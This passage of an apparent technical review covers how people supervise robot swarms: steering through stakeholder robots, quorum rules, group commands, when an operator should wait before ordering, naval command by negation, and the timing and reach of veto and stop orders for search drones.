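The flock had 25 seconds to settle. For the next 200 seconds the stakeholders received a fixed point a short distance from where the flock's center had been, which encouraged them to turn and circle. The input then stopped, and the simulation ran for another 50 seconds to see whether the ring lasted. Brown and colleagues repeated this ten times for each combination of priority and number of stakeholders. They used an idealized operator who gave a constant command, with no real people or robots. A later analysis looked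 closely at four combinations:

| Stakeholders | Priority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.7 | The flock turned into a ring |
| 30 | 0.3 | The flock did not switch, because the operator had too little influence |
| 20 | 1.0 | The group lost connectivity |
| 90 | 1.0 | The group formed an unstable pattern that was almost a ring |

To see what went wrong, Brown and colleagues calculated the group's algebraic connectivity, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix L = D − A. Here A records which robots influence each other, and D records how many such links each robot has. The eigenvalue is zero if the network has split into separate pieces, and it is higher when the network is better connected. After scaling for group size, an undisturbed flock scored about 0.70 and an undisturbed ring about 0.44.

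With 40 stakeholders at a priority of 0.7, the stakeholders, the ordinary robots and the whole group all scored closer to a ring. With 90 at 1.0, the whole group scored like a ring, but the stakeholders and the ordinary robots, taken separately, still scored like flocks. The robots in that run settled into a proper ring once the operator stopped steering, but this was partly luck. In the original trials, groups with many stakeholders at full priority were less likely to remain a ring, because the stakeholders had circled the operator's point as a flock and never spread out.

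These failures show how span and persistence depend on each other. Thirty stakeholders at a low priority mostly do what their neighbors do. Twenty at full priority obey the operator but lose contact with the rest, and are too few to bring the others along. With 90, the operator's command overrides the attraction between robots that normally helps form the ring. The ordinary robots also respond with a delay, so the operator has to maintain the command until they catch up.

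Switching the swarm from a ring to a flock gave similar results. Fifty stakeholders at a priority of 0.5 switched the group, while ten split it. With 40 at full priority, the stakeholders ignored the ordinary robots, which formed a flock behind them. When the command stopped, the stakeholders were in a separate clump some distance ahead.

So the search operator might need only five guides to take a flock up the valley, but about 40 to make it circle a collapsed house. The operator's workload need not grow with that number, since all 40 receive the same point on the map. But radio traffic does grow, and more robots must carry a working receiver.

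### Quorum rules

A quorum rule can reduce the number of robots the operator must communicate with. Brown and colleagues gave the ordinary robots a rule like that of some animals and bacteria, which change their behavior only when enough of their neighbors have done so. Each robot can tell which of its neighbors are stakeholders. If it senses more than a threshold number Q of stakeholders, it is attracted to and aligns with only them. Otherwise it ignores them and follows the ordinary robots.

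As the swarm grew from 100 to 400 robots, the number of stakeholders needed to switch the pattern rose steeply without the rule but stayed roughly constant with it. The rule lets stakeholders convert the robots around them instead of having their influence diluted among a growing number of neighbors.

If a few robots can convert a swarm, a few faulty ones can also mislead it. Raising Q guards against this because scattered faulty stakeholders will rarely be numerous enough around any one robot. In tests with 100 robots, higher thresholds made a switch less likely for a given number of stakeholders, so the designer has to choose between a swarm that responds to few stakeholders and one that tolerates faults.

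The experiments don't show that a swarm can have both. The larger swarms were tested with Q at 0, so one nearby stakeholder was enough to convert a robot. Protective thresholds were tested only in swarms of up to 100 robots. A swarm of 400 with a threshold of 5 might still need fewer stakeholders than one without a quorum rule, but these results don't show how many.

### How a swarm can choose and replace its own leaders

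If the operator picks five leaders before launch and three of them crash, the remaining two may be in the wrong places. One solution is to let the robots choose their own leaders. *Human control of robot swarms with dynamic leaders* adapts random competition clustering, a method that wireless sensor networks use to pick a head for each cluster of sensors. The method guarantees that every robot is within a set number of communication links of a leader. The operator steers whichever robots are leaders at the moment.

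A person standing among the robots could also choose one by looking at it. Walker describes a system in which every robot scores how directly the person is facing it. The robots compare scores, and the one with the highest becomes the leader and takes orders by gesture. The system worked at distances of 1 to 4 meters, which is useful for a rescuer at the edge of a collapsed building but not for an operator in a command post.

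In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (2024), Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues describe robots that organize themselves into a tree by communicating with robots nearby. Reports travel up the tree to one robot at the top, which the researchers call the brain, and instructions travel down. The tree can split into smaller trees, each with its own brain, or merge with another. If the brain fails, another robot takes its place. The researchers demonstrated the system on real drones and ground robots, including during failures, and in simulated swarms of up to 250 robots.

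A supervisor could connect to whichever robot is at the top of the tree. That single connection gives a view of the whole tree, and losing the top robot need not end the mission, because another can replace it. But the replacement has to know what the supervisor last ordered. If the supervisor has just declared the east ridge too dangerous and only the old top robot received the message, the new one may send robots there.

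### Herding a group that cannot be commanded

All of these methods assume that the ordinary robots run software designed to respond to leaders or to each other. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) studies how a person could move a group that wasn't designed to respond this way, such as birds on a runway, using a helper robot that acts like a sheepdog. The helper is a predator in the sense used above, since the animals move away from it.

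In a virtual-reality game, 24 people had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. In one condition they steered the helper continuously with a joystick. In the other they pressed buttons for "flank left," "flank right," "drive" and "stop," and the helper worked out its own path. For "drive," it headed for the point

P = C − (R + d)u

where C is the center of the group's outline, R is the distance from there to the farthest corner of the outline, d is a safety margin and u is an arrow of length one pointing toward the pen. This puts the helper behind the group and just outside it. As the animals move, the helper recalculates the point.

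People penned an average of 20 animals with the buttons and ten with the joystick, and reported a lower workload with the buttons (9.7 against 11.9 on a 21-point scale). In the earlier fish simulations, predators seemed hard to steer with because the animals scattered out of range. Much of that difficulty seems to come from having to place the predator by hand. Ten of the 24 people still preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two. One wanted to be able to adjust the helper's arcs around the group, because they were sometimes too tight.

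The hardest groups were the loosely connected ones, which tended to split. A single straggler could pull the calculated center away from the main group, so Yadav and colleagues had the software ignore subgroups of fewer than three. The helper knew the position of every animal, and the field was flat and had no obstacles. A real helper would lose sight of some animals, and the study used no physical robots.

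Herding might also work on robots. If some of the search robots lost their receivers but still avoided collisions, a helper could in principle push them back toward the base. No one would need to repair or identify them first. Herding would not work on a robot that avoids collisions by stopping.

### Whether a leader makes the swarm centralized again

A leader seems to undo the protection that decentralization gives against losing a single robot. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that if the human has too much control, the group becomes a centralized system with a single point of failure. The objection applies most strongly to a single explicit leader, because the other robots copy it directly and may follow it into a ravine.

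If a central planner fails, the robots that depend on it get no new tasks, whereas stakeholders that stop receiving commands go back to following their neighbors. The ring that 40 stakeholders had created kept turning after the idealized operator stopped sending commands. The search robots would also keep searching without leaders, though perhaps in the wrong valley.

Zhu and colleagues' tree is a harder case because the robot at the top coordinates the others. By a strict definition, the swarm is not decentralized while the tree exists, and the researchers call its coordination locally centralized. They avoid a permanent single point of failure by making the top robot replaceable. Whether that is enough depends on how long replacement takes and what the robots do in the meantime.

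Spare leaders protect against a broken leader, and a quorum rule can limit the damage from a few faulty ones. A leader captured by an enemy is harder to deal with, since it may keep working normally. Neither spare leaders nor a quorum rule protects against a mistake by the operator. If the operator misreads the map and sends all the leaders toward a flooded road, they will agree with one another, and a quorum rule may help the wrong order spread.

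## Commanding the behavior of the whole group

An operator can also send an order such as "search this valley" to all 100 search robots at once, instead of going through leaders. The robots then work out where each of them goes.

### The group's state as the thing to manage

Brown and colleagues argue that the state of the group, rather than any single robot, is the natural thing for a person to perceive and control. As long as a flock is an attractor, the operator only has to remember that it is a flock and where it is going. If people do manage swarms this way, useful swarms should have stable patterns that people can recognize from a few robots. People should also be able to switch a swarm from one pattern to another and adjust a pattern without destroying it, for example by turning a flock or moving a ring.

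In simulations of adjusting a pattern, stakeholders slowly tugged a ring of robots to a new place. The center of a ring can move at no more than π/4 (about 79 percent) of the robots' own speed. When the stakeholders went too fast, they broke away from the ring or turned it into a flock. An operator who manages the group has to learn limits like this one, which apply to the ring as a whole rather than to individual robots.

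Brown and colleagues acknowledge that confirming all these predictions would not prove their claim. People might, for instance, turn a flock successfully by watching one robot near the front.

### Managing four flocks at once

If a flock works as a single unit, it should be possible to calculate fan-out for flocks the same way as for robots. Brown and colleagues tested this with 34 people and analyzed the results of 33. Each person managed four simulated flocks of 100 robots but could see only one flock at a time. The task was to keep each flock within 5 degrees of a target heading that drifted at random. People steered with a point on the screen that attracted the flock's stakeholders. The study therefore tested whether people can manage groups as units, but their input went through selected robots rather than to the whole group.

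The prediction came from the fan-out formula with an added observation time, OT, which is how long it takes to work out where the flock is heading:

FO = 1 + NT / (IT + OT)

With the easy version of the controls, people steered through 70 stakeholders, saw 20 robots, and needed about 5.5 seconds to observe and correct a flock. With the hard version, they steered through 40 stakeholders, saw two robots, and needed about 18.5 seconds. A flock could go about 19 seconds without attention when the target was fairly steady, and about 6 seconds when it was unsteady. A flock counted as managed if it was on course for at least half of the run, excluding the first 56 seconds.

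| Controls | Target | Predicted fan-out | Measured fan-out | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Steady | 4 | 2.93 | 220 |
| Easy | Restless | 2 | 1.72 | 254 |
| Hard | Steady | 2 | 1.48 | 286 |
| Hard | Restless | 1 | 0.51 | 324 |

With easy controls and a steady target, people kept almost three flocks on course, or nearly 300 robots. The formula predicted which conditions would be harder but overestimated fan-out every time. In the hardest condition the average person could not manage even one flock, but the formula never gives a value below 1 because it assumes that a person who attends to one unit all the time can keep it in order. Looser criteria than 5 degrees and half the time would have raised the numbers.

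The two middle conditions had almost the same fan-out, but people found the one with hard controls more tiring. Seeing and steering fewer robots seems to take more effort even when the results are no worse.

Pilot tests had shown that people took too long to judge a flock's direction for themselves, so software estimated it and the screen displayed the estimate with a margin of uncertainty. The study also had no condition in which people managed robots one by one. It is good evidence that a person can treat a flock as a unit, but much weaker evidence about whether people naturally see it as one.

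### Four kinds of group command

Group commands differ in what the operator sends and in which robots respond:

| Command | What the operator sends | Who receives it | How it becomes motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a behavior | A name, such as "disperse" | Every robot | Each robot starts running the rule with that name |
| Set a parameter | A number, such as the distance to keep from neighbors | Every robot | Each robot keeps its rule but uses the new number |
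| Draw a region | A boundary on a map | Every robot in the group | The robots divide the region, and each moves to its part |
| Place a beacon or scent trail | A location and an instruction | Robots that come near it, now or later | Each robot reacts while it is in range |

The first method needs a library of behaviors stored on the robots. MIT CSAIL's *What is a "Swarm"?* describes a library of about forty behaviors, designed to give predictable results alone or in combination. Dispersal shows how a single command can move a whole group. In a version that Kolling and colleagues describe, every robot acts as if other robots and obstacles were pushing it away, and moves until the pushes balance. In experiments with 100 robots, the group spread through a realistic office environment and came to rest.

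The operator still has to choose the right behavior. In another experiment that Kolling and colleagues report, people chose between dispersing and gathering a swarm to cover as much as possible of an area with obstacles. Over 50 trials, their share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 percent.

Parameters allow finer adjustments, but the same setting can produce different group behavior depending on what the group was doing before. In the fish model of Couzin and colleagues, an operator could turn a ring into a flock by widening the orientation zone, but restoring the old value would not necessarily bring the ring back. Designers usually fix the parameters before launch, and Kolling and colleagues found few systems that let an operator change them. One of these gave simulated drones a "personality" that included a level of conformity. The operator could mark an area as likely to contain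 targets, and each drone's conformity determined whether it accepted the suggestion.

Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, made the strength of the operator's influence itself a parameter. Each drone follows the repulsion, orientation and attraction rules of the fish model to get a direction d, and then adds the operator's input u:

d′ = d + αu

At α = 0 the operator has no effect on the swarm, and at high values the swarm mostly follows the operator. The operator moves two handheld controllers in virtual reality, and the software computes u for each drone from its position and motion relative to the controllers. Sixteen simulated drones got through a narrow canyon only when a person guided them. Every drone responds to the operator, so the swarm can't leave its ordinary members behind, as a flock led by a few stakeholders can. But this method requires more than a broadcast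 does, because the software has to know where each drone is.

A region is the most natural command for the search robots, because the operator already thinks about the search in terms of a map. In one method that Kolling and colleagues describe, robots gradually divide a bounded area as they move through it, until together they can see all of it. The robots need a shared way of describing locations to agree on where the boundary is.

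Beacons and scent trails also depend on location, but they stay in place. A virtual beacon that means "search slowly here" affects even a robot that arrives ten minutes later, whereas an order to disperse affects only the robots that receive it. A virtual scent trail works like a beacon, except that it fades. Operators have used such trails to control up to 50,000 robots in simulation, according to Kolling and colleagues. Robots can also use virtual scents to send information to people. In a proposed building search, the robot that finds a victim releases a scent that spreads from robot to robot until it reaches a rescuer, who sees the information on a head-mounted display. Beacons are harder for beginners, who did better in one test by choosing behaviors directly.

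### Dividing a swarm into units

A search may need different behavior in different places. Beal (2012), in *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms*, proposes handling this the way armies do. Officers divide their forces into units and often assign them by area, as in "responsible for everything south of the river." A person commanding a swarm could do the same and hand some units to other people.

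Beal treats the swarm as a continuous material that fills the space between the vehicles. An order assigns an arrow, meaning a direction and a speed, to every point in that space. Suppose the operator wants the search robots west of a stream to move up the valley and spread out:

1. The operator selects the area west of the stream. Each robot there becomes a member of the unit.
2. The order to move up the valley produces one set of arrows, all pointing the same way. The order to spread out produces another, pointing away from the middle of the unit.
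3. Each robot adds the two arrows for its own position.
4. Safety software adjusts the result if the robot is about to hit something. Maintenance software takes over any robot that needs power or repairs and sends it back to base.

An order specifies the unit's position and density, so the operator doesn't have to revise it when three robots leave to recharge. If two orders conflict, the one for the smaller, more specific unit takes priority. A robot with no orders stays idle, but its safety and maintenance software keeps running.

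Some commands don't suit this approach. "Form a triangle" has no clear meaning in a harbor full of islands and peninsulas, where straight lines between vehicles may cross land, though commands about density, position and connectedness still make sense there. The vehicles must also communicate fairly reliably with nearby vehicles, know roughly where their neighbors are, and be able to move approximately as the arrows require. These requirements rule out tight spaces and skilled work such as opening doors, so the search robots would need another form of control inside a collapsed house.

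Beal demonstrated several maneuvers with two units in a simulated swarm of 100 vehicles. In one, both units kept a long, thin shape while moving apart and to the right, together forming a chevron. The demonstration shows that simple orders can be combined into more complex ones, but not that an officer under pressure would find them easy to use.

### Why one command can serve 100 robots

A group command takes the supervisor no more effort for 100 robots than for ten because each robot uses its own computer to calculate its path from what it knows about its neighbors, and all the robots do this at the same time.

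Suppose the valley forks and the operator wants half the robots in each branch. The operator has to decide how to divide them, give two orders and watch two groups. Kolling and colleagues expect most operators to face this problem, since studies with complex tasks usually involve subgroups. If the groups don't affect one another, the operator's work grows in proportion to the number of groups, and the fan-out formula applies to groups instead of robots. If each group needed as much attention as a single search robot, the operator could manage at most 16 groups. But dividing the 100 robots into 50 pairs would remove most of the advantage over supervising each robot.

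The number of groups depends more on the task than on the size of the swarm. A valley with three branches needs three groups whether there are 30 robots or 300.

The operator's work can also grow faster than the number of groups. Two flocks that pass close together may mix, because a robot lines up with any neighbor it senses, and the operator then has to separate them. Five groups make 10 pairs that could interfere in this way, and ten groups make 45. Kolling and colleagues suspect that interference will be worse when operators choose behaviors for whole groups than when they steer through leaders. One of Beal's orders keeps two units apart, which would leave some of this work to the robots.

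### When the operator should wait

In some swarms, a command works better if the operator first waits for the group to settle, a property called neglect benevolence. An operator supervising individual robots, by contrast, should usually get to each one as soon as possible.

The simulated flock in Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, shows how an early command can break up a group:

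1. The operator orders all the robots to head north. Each robot has a large random error in its sense of direction, so they set off in different directions.
2. Every two seconds, each robot turns to the average heading of itself and its neighbors. After enough rounds, robots that remain connected agree on a heading.
3. If the operator gives a new order before then, each robot makes a new error and the averaging starts again.
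4. Meanwhile the robots drift apart. They move at half a meter per second and sense neighbors up to 4 meters away. Two robots that start 3 meters apart, with headings that differ by 60 degrees, can lose contact in two seconds.
5. Robots that have lost contact no longer average their headings with each other, so the flock may split into groups that go different ways.

The operator could also order the robots to stay between 1.5 and 3 meters from their neighbors. This helped hold the flock together, but it interfered with the averaging if the order came too early. The robots judged their neighbors' headings by watching them move, and a robot adjusting its spacing isn't moving in its intended direction.

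Walker and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 of these robots around a field to find 40 targets. A target counted as found when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. Each person did the task without a delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands given | Connectivity |
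|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

The delay made people wait to see what their last order had done. They gave fewer orders, and the swarm stayed better connected. This supports the explanation of why flocks break up, but it doesn't show that waiting helped with the task. People found the most targets without a delay, when they also gave the most orders. Kolling and colleagues later summarized the study as showing that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse, but these results don't support so strong a claim. The fairest comparison may be between no delay and a delay with the predictive display, because the display made up for some of the outdated information. People with the delay and the display gave about a third fewer orders than people without a delay and found about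 as many targets, so the extra orders seem to have helped little.

People also differed in how often they used the spacing order. Those who frequently used it kept the swarm better connected but had larger errors in its heading. Those who rarely used it covered less ground with enough robots to detect a target. Both groups found similar numbers of targets.

### Why an early order can delay a formation

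A swarm can also lose time without breaking up. Suppose a robot covers half the remaining distance to its assigned place every second. It is at 0 meters, heading for 8 meters, when the operator decides it should go to 4 meters instead.

If the operator gives the new order at once, the robot moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 meters, and after four seconds it is still 25 centimeters short of its new place at 4 meters. If the operator waits one second, the old order takes the robot to exactly 4 meters, and the new order only has to keep it there. The early order is slower because the robot slows down as it approaches its goal. Waiting would be a mistake if the new place were behind the robot, at −4 meters. In a whole formation, the robots pass their new places at different times, so the best moment for the order is a compromise.

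*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the idea and proves that it occurs in a class of linear systems, in which rates of change are weighted sums of the system's current values and the inputs. It also presents an algorithm that calculates the best time for an order. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) states the result more broadly, for all stable linear systems whose rules don't change over time. The proof doesn't mean that waiting is usually better, because the definition requires only that an immediate order make performance worse in some states. It also doesn't cover a flock whose members gain and lose neighbors as they move, since the rules for who influences whom keep changing.

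Sycara gives two examples of how much the timing of an order can matter. In one, an immediate order split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while all of them reached it after a delayed order. In the other, a formation experiment, an order after 10.0 seconds came too early, and the best time to give it was 20.6 seconds. The swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the order.

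People can learn to time these commands to some extent. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, asked people to choose when to send a swarm from one formation to another. With practice they came close to the best time, and they did better when the display showed the values the robots were reaching agreement on. Sycara suggests they needed this help because people recognize a group when its members move together, and a swarm changing formation offers few such cues.

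Alternatively, the operator could give the order immediately and let software hold it until the best moment. The software would need a good model of the swarm and up-to-date information about it. An operator with several groups can also use the waiting time to attend to another group. But a settled flock still drifts off course, as the flocks in Brown and colleagues' study did, so the operator has to act after the group has settled and before it has drifted too far.

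### Whether the operator can rely on the result

The main objection to commanding the whole group is that the operator can't guarantee the result. An order to disperse changes the rule that each search robot follows, but every robot can follow that rule correctly while the swarm leaves half the valley unsearched. No robot has a plan for the whole group that the operator could check in advance.

Engineers can sometimes prove what a rule will do before anyone uses it. Kolling and colleagues describe such proofs for gathering. If each robot knows its own location and shares it with its neighbors, the group will meet at one point under certain conditions on the network, even if the links between robots change. The main proof assumes there are no obstacles. Later researchers found a method that needs much less information. Each robot senses only whether another robot is within a narrow angle ahead.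 Some methods of covering an area also have guarantees about how long a given number of robots will take.

A different kind of analysis tests whether the operator's controls suit the task. In *Analyzing Human-Swarm Interactions Using Control Lyapunov Functions and Optimal Control*, de la Croix uses a mathematical function that works like a measure of distance from the desired formation. If the operator always has some input that reduces this distance, the formation is achievable with those controls. This test can show that a joystick or a set of commands is inadequate before anyone trains with it. As with the controllability of leaders, a successful result means that suitable inputs exist, but a person still has to find them.

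Software can help find good sequences of behaviors. In *Automated Sequencing of Swarm Behaviors for Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara (2017) start with a library of behaviors, fixed times for switching between them and a way to score the result. Their algorithm provably finds the sequence with the highest score. They applied it to navigation and to covering a changing area, and it was useful even when nobody had designed the behaviors for the task. In *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (2017), they also let the algorithm choose how long each behavior lasts. The guarantee is weaker, because the durations are only locally optimal and the order of the goals is only within a known margin of the best one.

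With tools like these, the operator could specify a result and use software to choose the rules. The operator would no longer have to guess a rule's effect, but would depend on how well the model matches the real swarm.

Kolling and colleagues note that researchers have to simplify their models' assumptions to keep the proofs manageable. Communication is especially hard to model because the network affects how the robots move, and their movement changes the network. A human operator adds to the problem, since each order moves the robots and may break links the proof relies on. In a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Nagavalli showed that changing the timing of some robots' updates, and nothing else, can shift the point on which the entire swarm agrees.

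These methods therefore work best for single behaviors and short sequences in known conditions. The operator of the search robots could reasonably trust an order to gather in an open field, but an order to disperse through smoke and fallen trees needs testing with real robots, and the result may not hold in the next valley. Even a valid proof may cover less than the operator assumes. A proof that the robots will all meet at one point doesn't specify their routes, so some may try to cross a flooded road.

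## Holding a veto over the whole swarm

If a swarm's decisions are mostly good, giving the operator a veto takes the least effort on their part, and no robot stands idle waiting for an answer. Suppose 30 of 100 search robots are about to leave a valley for the next ridge. An operator commanding the group would have had to notice that the valley was finished, choose the ridge and send the order, while an operator with a veto only has to look at the plan and do nothing if it seems sensible.

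Navies have worked this way with human subordinates for decades, and the fullest case for it comes from naval officers.

### Command by negation at sea

Before radar, a ship's captain could follow a battle from the bridge and sleep a few meters from it. Radar, aircraft and guided missiles then produced more information than one person could absorb and left less time to act on it. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, no captain could stay available and well informed around the clock. Captains therefore began to let warfare officers make decisions, usually about weapons, and listened in, stepping in only to change or forbid a decision. Australian officers call this command by veto, and Americans call it command by negation.

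In the 1970s, the U.S. Navy extended the idea from single ships to groups of ships with the composite warfare commander system. The Navy already had separate commanders for air defense, and Captain Stuart Landersman proposed adding them for fighting submarines and surface ships, with one officer over all of them. Captain P. J. Doerr, who had served in such a group, defended the system in the U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986). He expected a war with the Soviet Union to spread over most of the Norwegian Sea, with weapons so fast that commanders would have only tens of minutes to decide. He argued that "no single brain" could control that in detail, however good its staff and computers. The senior officer would make the large decisions and check selectively on how others carried them out.

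Subordinates announce their plans in a message with the words "unless otherwise directed", which the navy shortens to UNODIR. In return for this freedom, they report steadily, because a superior who doesn't know what is happening can't object to it.

In *Future Warfare and the Viability of Command by Negation*, Higgins (1996) lists the gains as quicker and more flexible decisions, smaller staffs and more innovative thinking. The drawbacks are a lack of uniformity, some duplicated effort and expertise that stays in one place. The faster decisions and duplicated effort should carry over to robots. A search swarm that decides locally will react to a blocked path at once, but two groups may search the same ravine.

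Higgins, a naval officer, also predicted that command by negation would not survive, because better networks would tempt senior officers to direct everything themselves. The doctrine survived, and American and Australian manuals still contain it, but the temptation was real. At a 2016 navy summit described in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, someone complained of staffs that sent rudder and engine orders to ships over chat. When the audience was asked who else had experienced control that close, a striking number of people raised their hands. A swarm operator with 100 live video feeds could easily go back to supervising each robot that closely.

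Navies also limit the practice. The delegate is a trained officer the captain trusts, who carries out a defined set of planned responses, mostly defensive or routine. The captain remains accountable and decides how much freedom to give for each kind of action. For example, a warfare officer may answer a radio challenge from another warship and report it immediately afterwards, but on Australian ships only the captain can authorize launching a long-range strike missile. The naval precedent therefore supports a veto over a list of actions for which delay is dangerous, but gives little support to a veto over everything a swarm might do.

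### What a working veto needs

A veto can fail at four points, and a failure at any one of them leaves the operator with a button that does nothing useful. The operator needs:

- notice of the intended action, before it happens
- enough time to judge it
- a stop order that reaches every robot concerned
- a stopped state that is safer than carrying on

Notice is the hardest of these for a decentralized swarm. A warfare officer knows what they are about to do and can put it in a message, but an emergent swarm can drift over the ridge without any robot having planned it. A swarm that votes on its next move is easier to supervise this way, because it can announce the result and wait before acting. For an emergent swarm, a designer would have to add a source of notice, such as software that predicts where the group is heading or a rule that any robot must report coming within 200 meters of the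 boundary. The rule is more dependable, but it covers only the actions that someone anticipated.

A supervisor also needs a working link to receive notice. McGeehan, a U.S. Navy officer, writes in *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1* that a commander may get little or no feedback from an autonomous vehicle when the force is keeping radio silence or an enemy is interfering with radio signals. He fears a military version of the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs followed their rules in a situation they had misread and briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* notes that distance and long missions further limit an operator's control underwater.

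The dependence is worse than it looks because command by negation treats silence as approval. If the operator doesn't object, the search robots can't distinguish agreement from a report that never arrived or an objection blocked by a hill. Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, criticizes command by negation partly because it relies on instant and constant communication over vulnerable networks. Schaub was writing about ships' captains, who can at least wonder why they got no reply. A robot will request an acknowledgment only if someone has programmed it to.

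The stop order has to reach every robot, which becomes less likely as the swarm grows. If each robot has a 99 percent chance of receiving the order, the chance that all 100 robots in a swarm receive it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so at least one will probably carry on. Sending the order three times raises the chance to about 99.99 percent if each loss is independent of the others. Repetition helps much less if one robot is in a cellar, where it will miss all three messages.

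Stopping is also not always safe. A robot on wheels can usually stop where it is, although it may block a narrow passage. A small helicopter drone can hover until its battery runs low, but then it has to land, perhaps on a road or a pond. A fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so its stopped state might be circling at a set height. If one drone in a hundred misses the message, it may fly through the others as they circle. Designers have to choose the stopped state for each kind of robot before launch, because an operator in a hurry will not have time to work it out.

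### How far a drone flies before it stops

Suppose the search robots are drones that fly at 15 meters per second, and a group of them turns toward a helicopter landing site. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice and 5 seconds to decide. The stop order then passes from drone to drone, and the farthest drone is 12 radio hops away at half a second per hop:

8 + 5 + (12 × 0.5) = 19 seconds

19 × 15 = 285 meters

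The farthest drone therefore flies 285 meters after the dangerous turn before it begins to brake. A drone one hop away gets the order after 13.5 seconds and flies about 200 meters. For the 5.5 seconds between the first drone getting the order and the last, part of the swarm has stopped and part has not, which could cause collisions in a tight formation.

These numbers are illustrative, and they are too low unless the operator sees the turn as it happens. If news of the turn has to travel 12 hops to reach the operator, the total rises to 25 seconds and 375 meters. Confirmation that the farthest drone has stopped takes another 6 seconds.

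Slowing the drones would help more than using faster radios. The person accounts for 13 of the 19 seconds, so even if the order reached every drone instantly, the farthest would still fly 195 meters. At 5 meters per second, it would fly 95 meters in the full 19 seconds.

The most effective change is to have the swarm wait before acting. If the robots announce an action and wait at least 19 seconds, or 25 if the announcement also has to travel, the operator can stop it before it starts. A search can wait that long before sending 30 robots to another ridge, but a robot can't wait that long to avoid a falling tree. The robots therefore have to avoid collisions themselves, and the operator can only review their actions afterwards. A naval officer defending a ship against a missile may likewise have only seconds, which is why captains agree on the responses in advance.

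### One action or the whole swarm

If the operator can veto each robot's actions separately, they face the same queue as when supervising each robot. Suppose each search robot announces one action every 300 seconds and the operator needs 5 seconds to judge it. A swarm of 100 search robots would then create 500 seconds of work every 300 seconds. The operator could keep up with at most 60 robots by working without a break, or 42 within the 70 percent limit on busy time.

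An overloaded operator is also harder to notice under a veto, because the robots keep going instead of slowing down to wait for consent. At least 40 of every 100 actions take place without anyone having looked at them, and the log records only that nobody objected.

A single stop for the whole swarm avoids the queue, but it also halts the robots that are working properly. If one robot is about to drive into a river and the operator stops all 100 for ten minutes, the search loses more than 16 robot-hours. One of the other robots might have been a minute away from finding a survivor. An operator who knows this will hesitate, and will take 10 or 20 seconds to decide instead of 5.

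As a middle option, the operator could broadcast a stop with a condition attached, such as "everyone west of the stream" or "no medical kit drops". Each robot checks whether the condition applies to it, so the operator doesn't have to select robots one by one. Forbidding the swarm to leave the valley would hold back the 30 robots and leave the rest searching. The robots must be able to check the condition themselves. They can't check one as vague as "stop if your next action would be a mistake", and a robot that has lost track of its position can't tell whether it is west of the stream.

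A partial stop can also disturb the robots it doesn't cover. In a flock, stopping a third of the robots may slow the others or split the group. A full stop is cruder, but its effects are easier to predict.

### Permission that expires

A robot that never receives a stop order keeps operating. Engineers usually solve this kind of problem by reversing the default, as with the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. Each robot gets permission to operate for a limited time, say 60 seconds, and the operator's station keeps renewing it. If no renewal arrives before the time runs out, the robot goes into its safe stopped state, so losing the link has the same effect as a veto.

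The length of the permission is a compromise. With 60 seconds, a drone at 15 meters per second can fly up to 900 meters after the last renewal goes out. With 20 seconds it can fly only 300, but the permission is already 6 seconds old when it reaches a drone 12 hops away. That drone will stop if the next renewal does not arrive within 14 seconds, which could happen whenever it goes behind a hill. Robots also have to count from when the station issued the permission, not from when they received it. Otherwise an old renewal still passing from robot to robot could keep part of the swarm going after the operator has withdrawn permission.

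If software sends the renewals, their arrival proves that the link works, but not that anyone is watching. Requiring the operator to press a button every minute turns the arrangement into a form of consent for the whole swarm, and people who press a button that often soon do it without thinking.

The main drawback is that anyone who can jam the link can stop the swarm without shooting down a single drone. This is a serious objection in war, where armies want autonomy largely because links fail. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, notes that Ukraine has reportedly fielded semiautonomous strike drones to defeat Russian jamming. Those drones would lose their resistance to jamming if their permission expired after a minute.

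For the search robots, it makes sense to let different permissions expire at different rates. Permission to keep searching inside the boundary could last until the battery runs out, because a robot that loses contact there does little harm and may find someone. Permission to cross the boundary or drop a kit could expire after 20 seconds. Jamming would then stop the riskier actions without stopping the search. This split works less well for an armed swarm, because the action that most needs a person's permission is also the action the enemy most wants to prevent.

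### Consent and veto in experiments

Automation researchers call it management by consent when a person is in the loop, and management by exception when a person is on the loop with a veto. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve people looked for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, under manual control, consent or exception. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 percent of the time for the others, and they weren't told which kind they had. People performed clearly better under consent than under manual control or exception, but the effects on workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

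Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of four attack drones gave a different result. The most automated version armed and fired whenever the rules of engagement allowed it, unless the operator vetoed the action. It performed best on several measures but also led to more friendly-fire deaths. Its operators showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without checking it.

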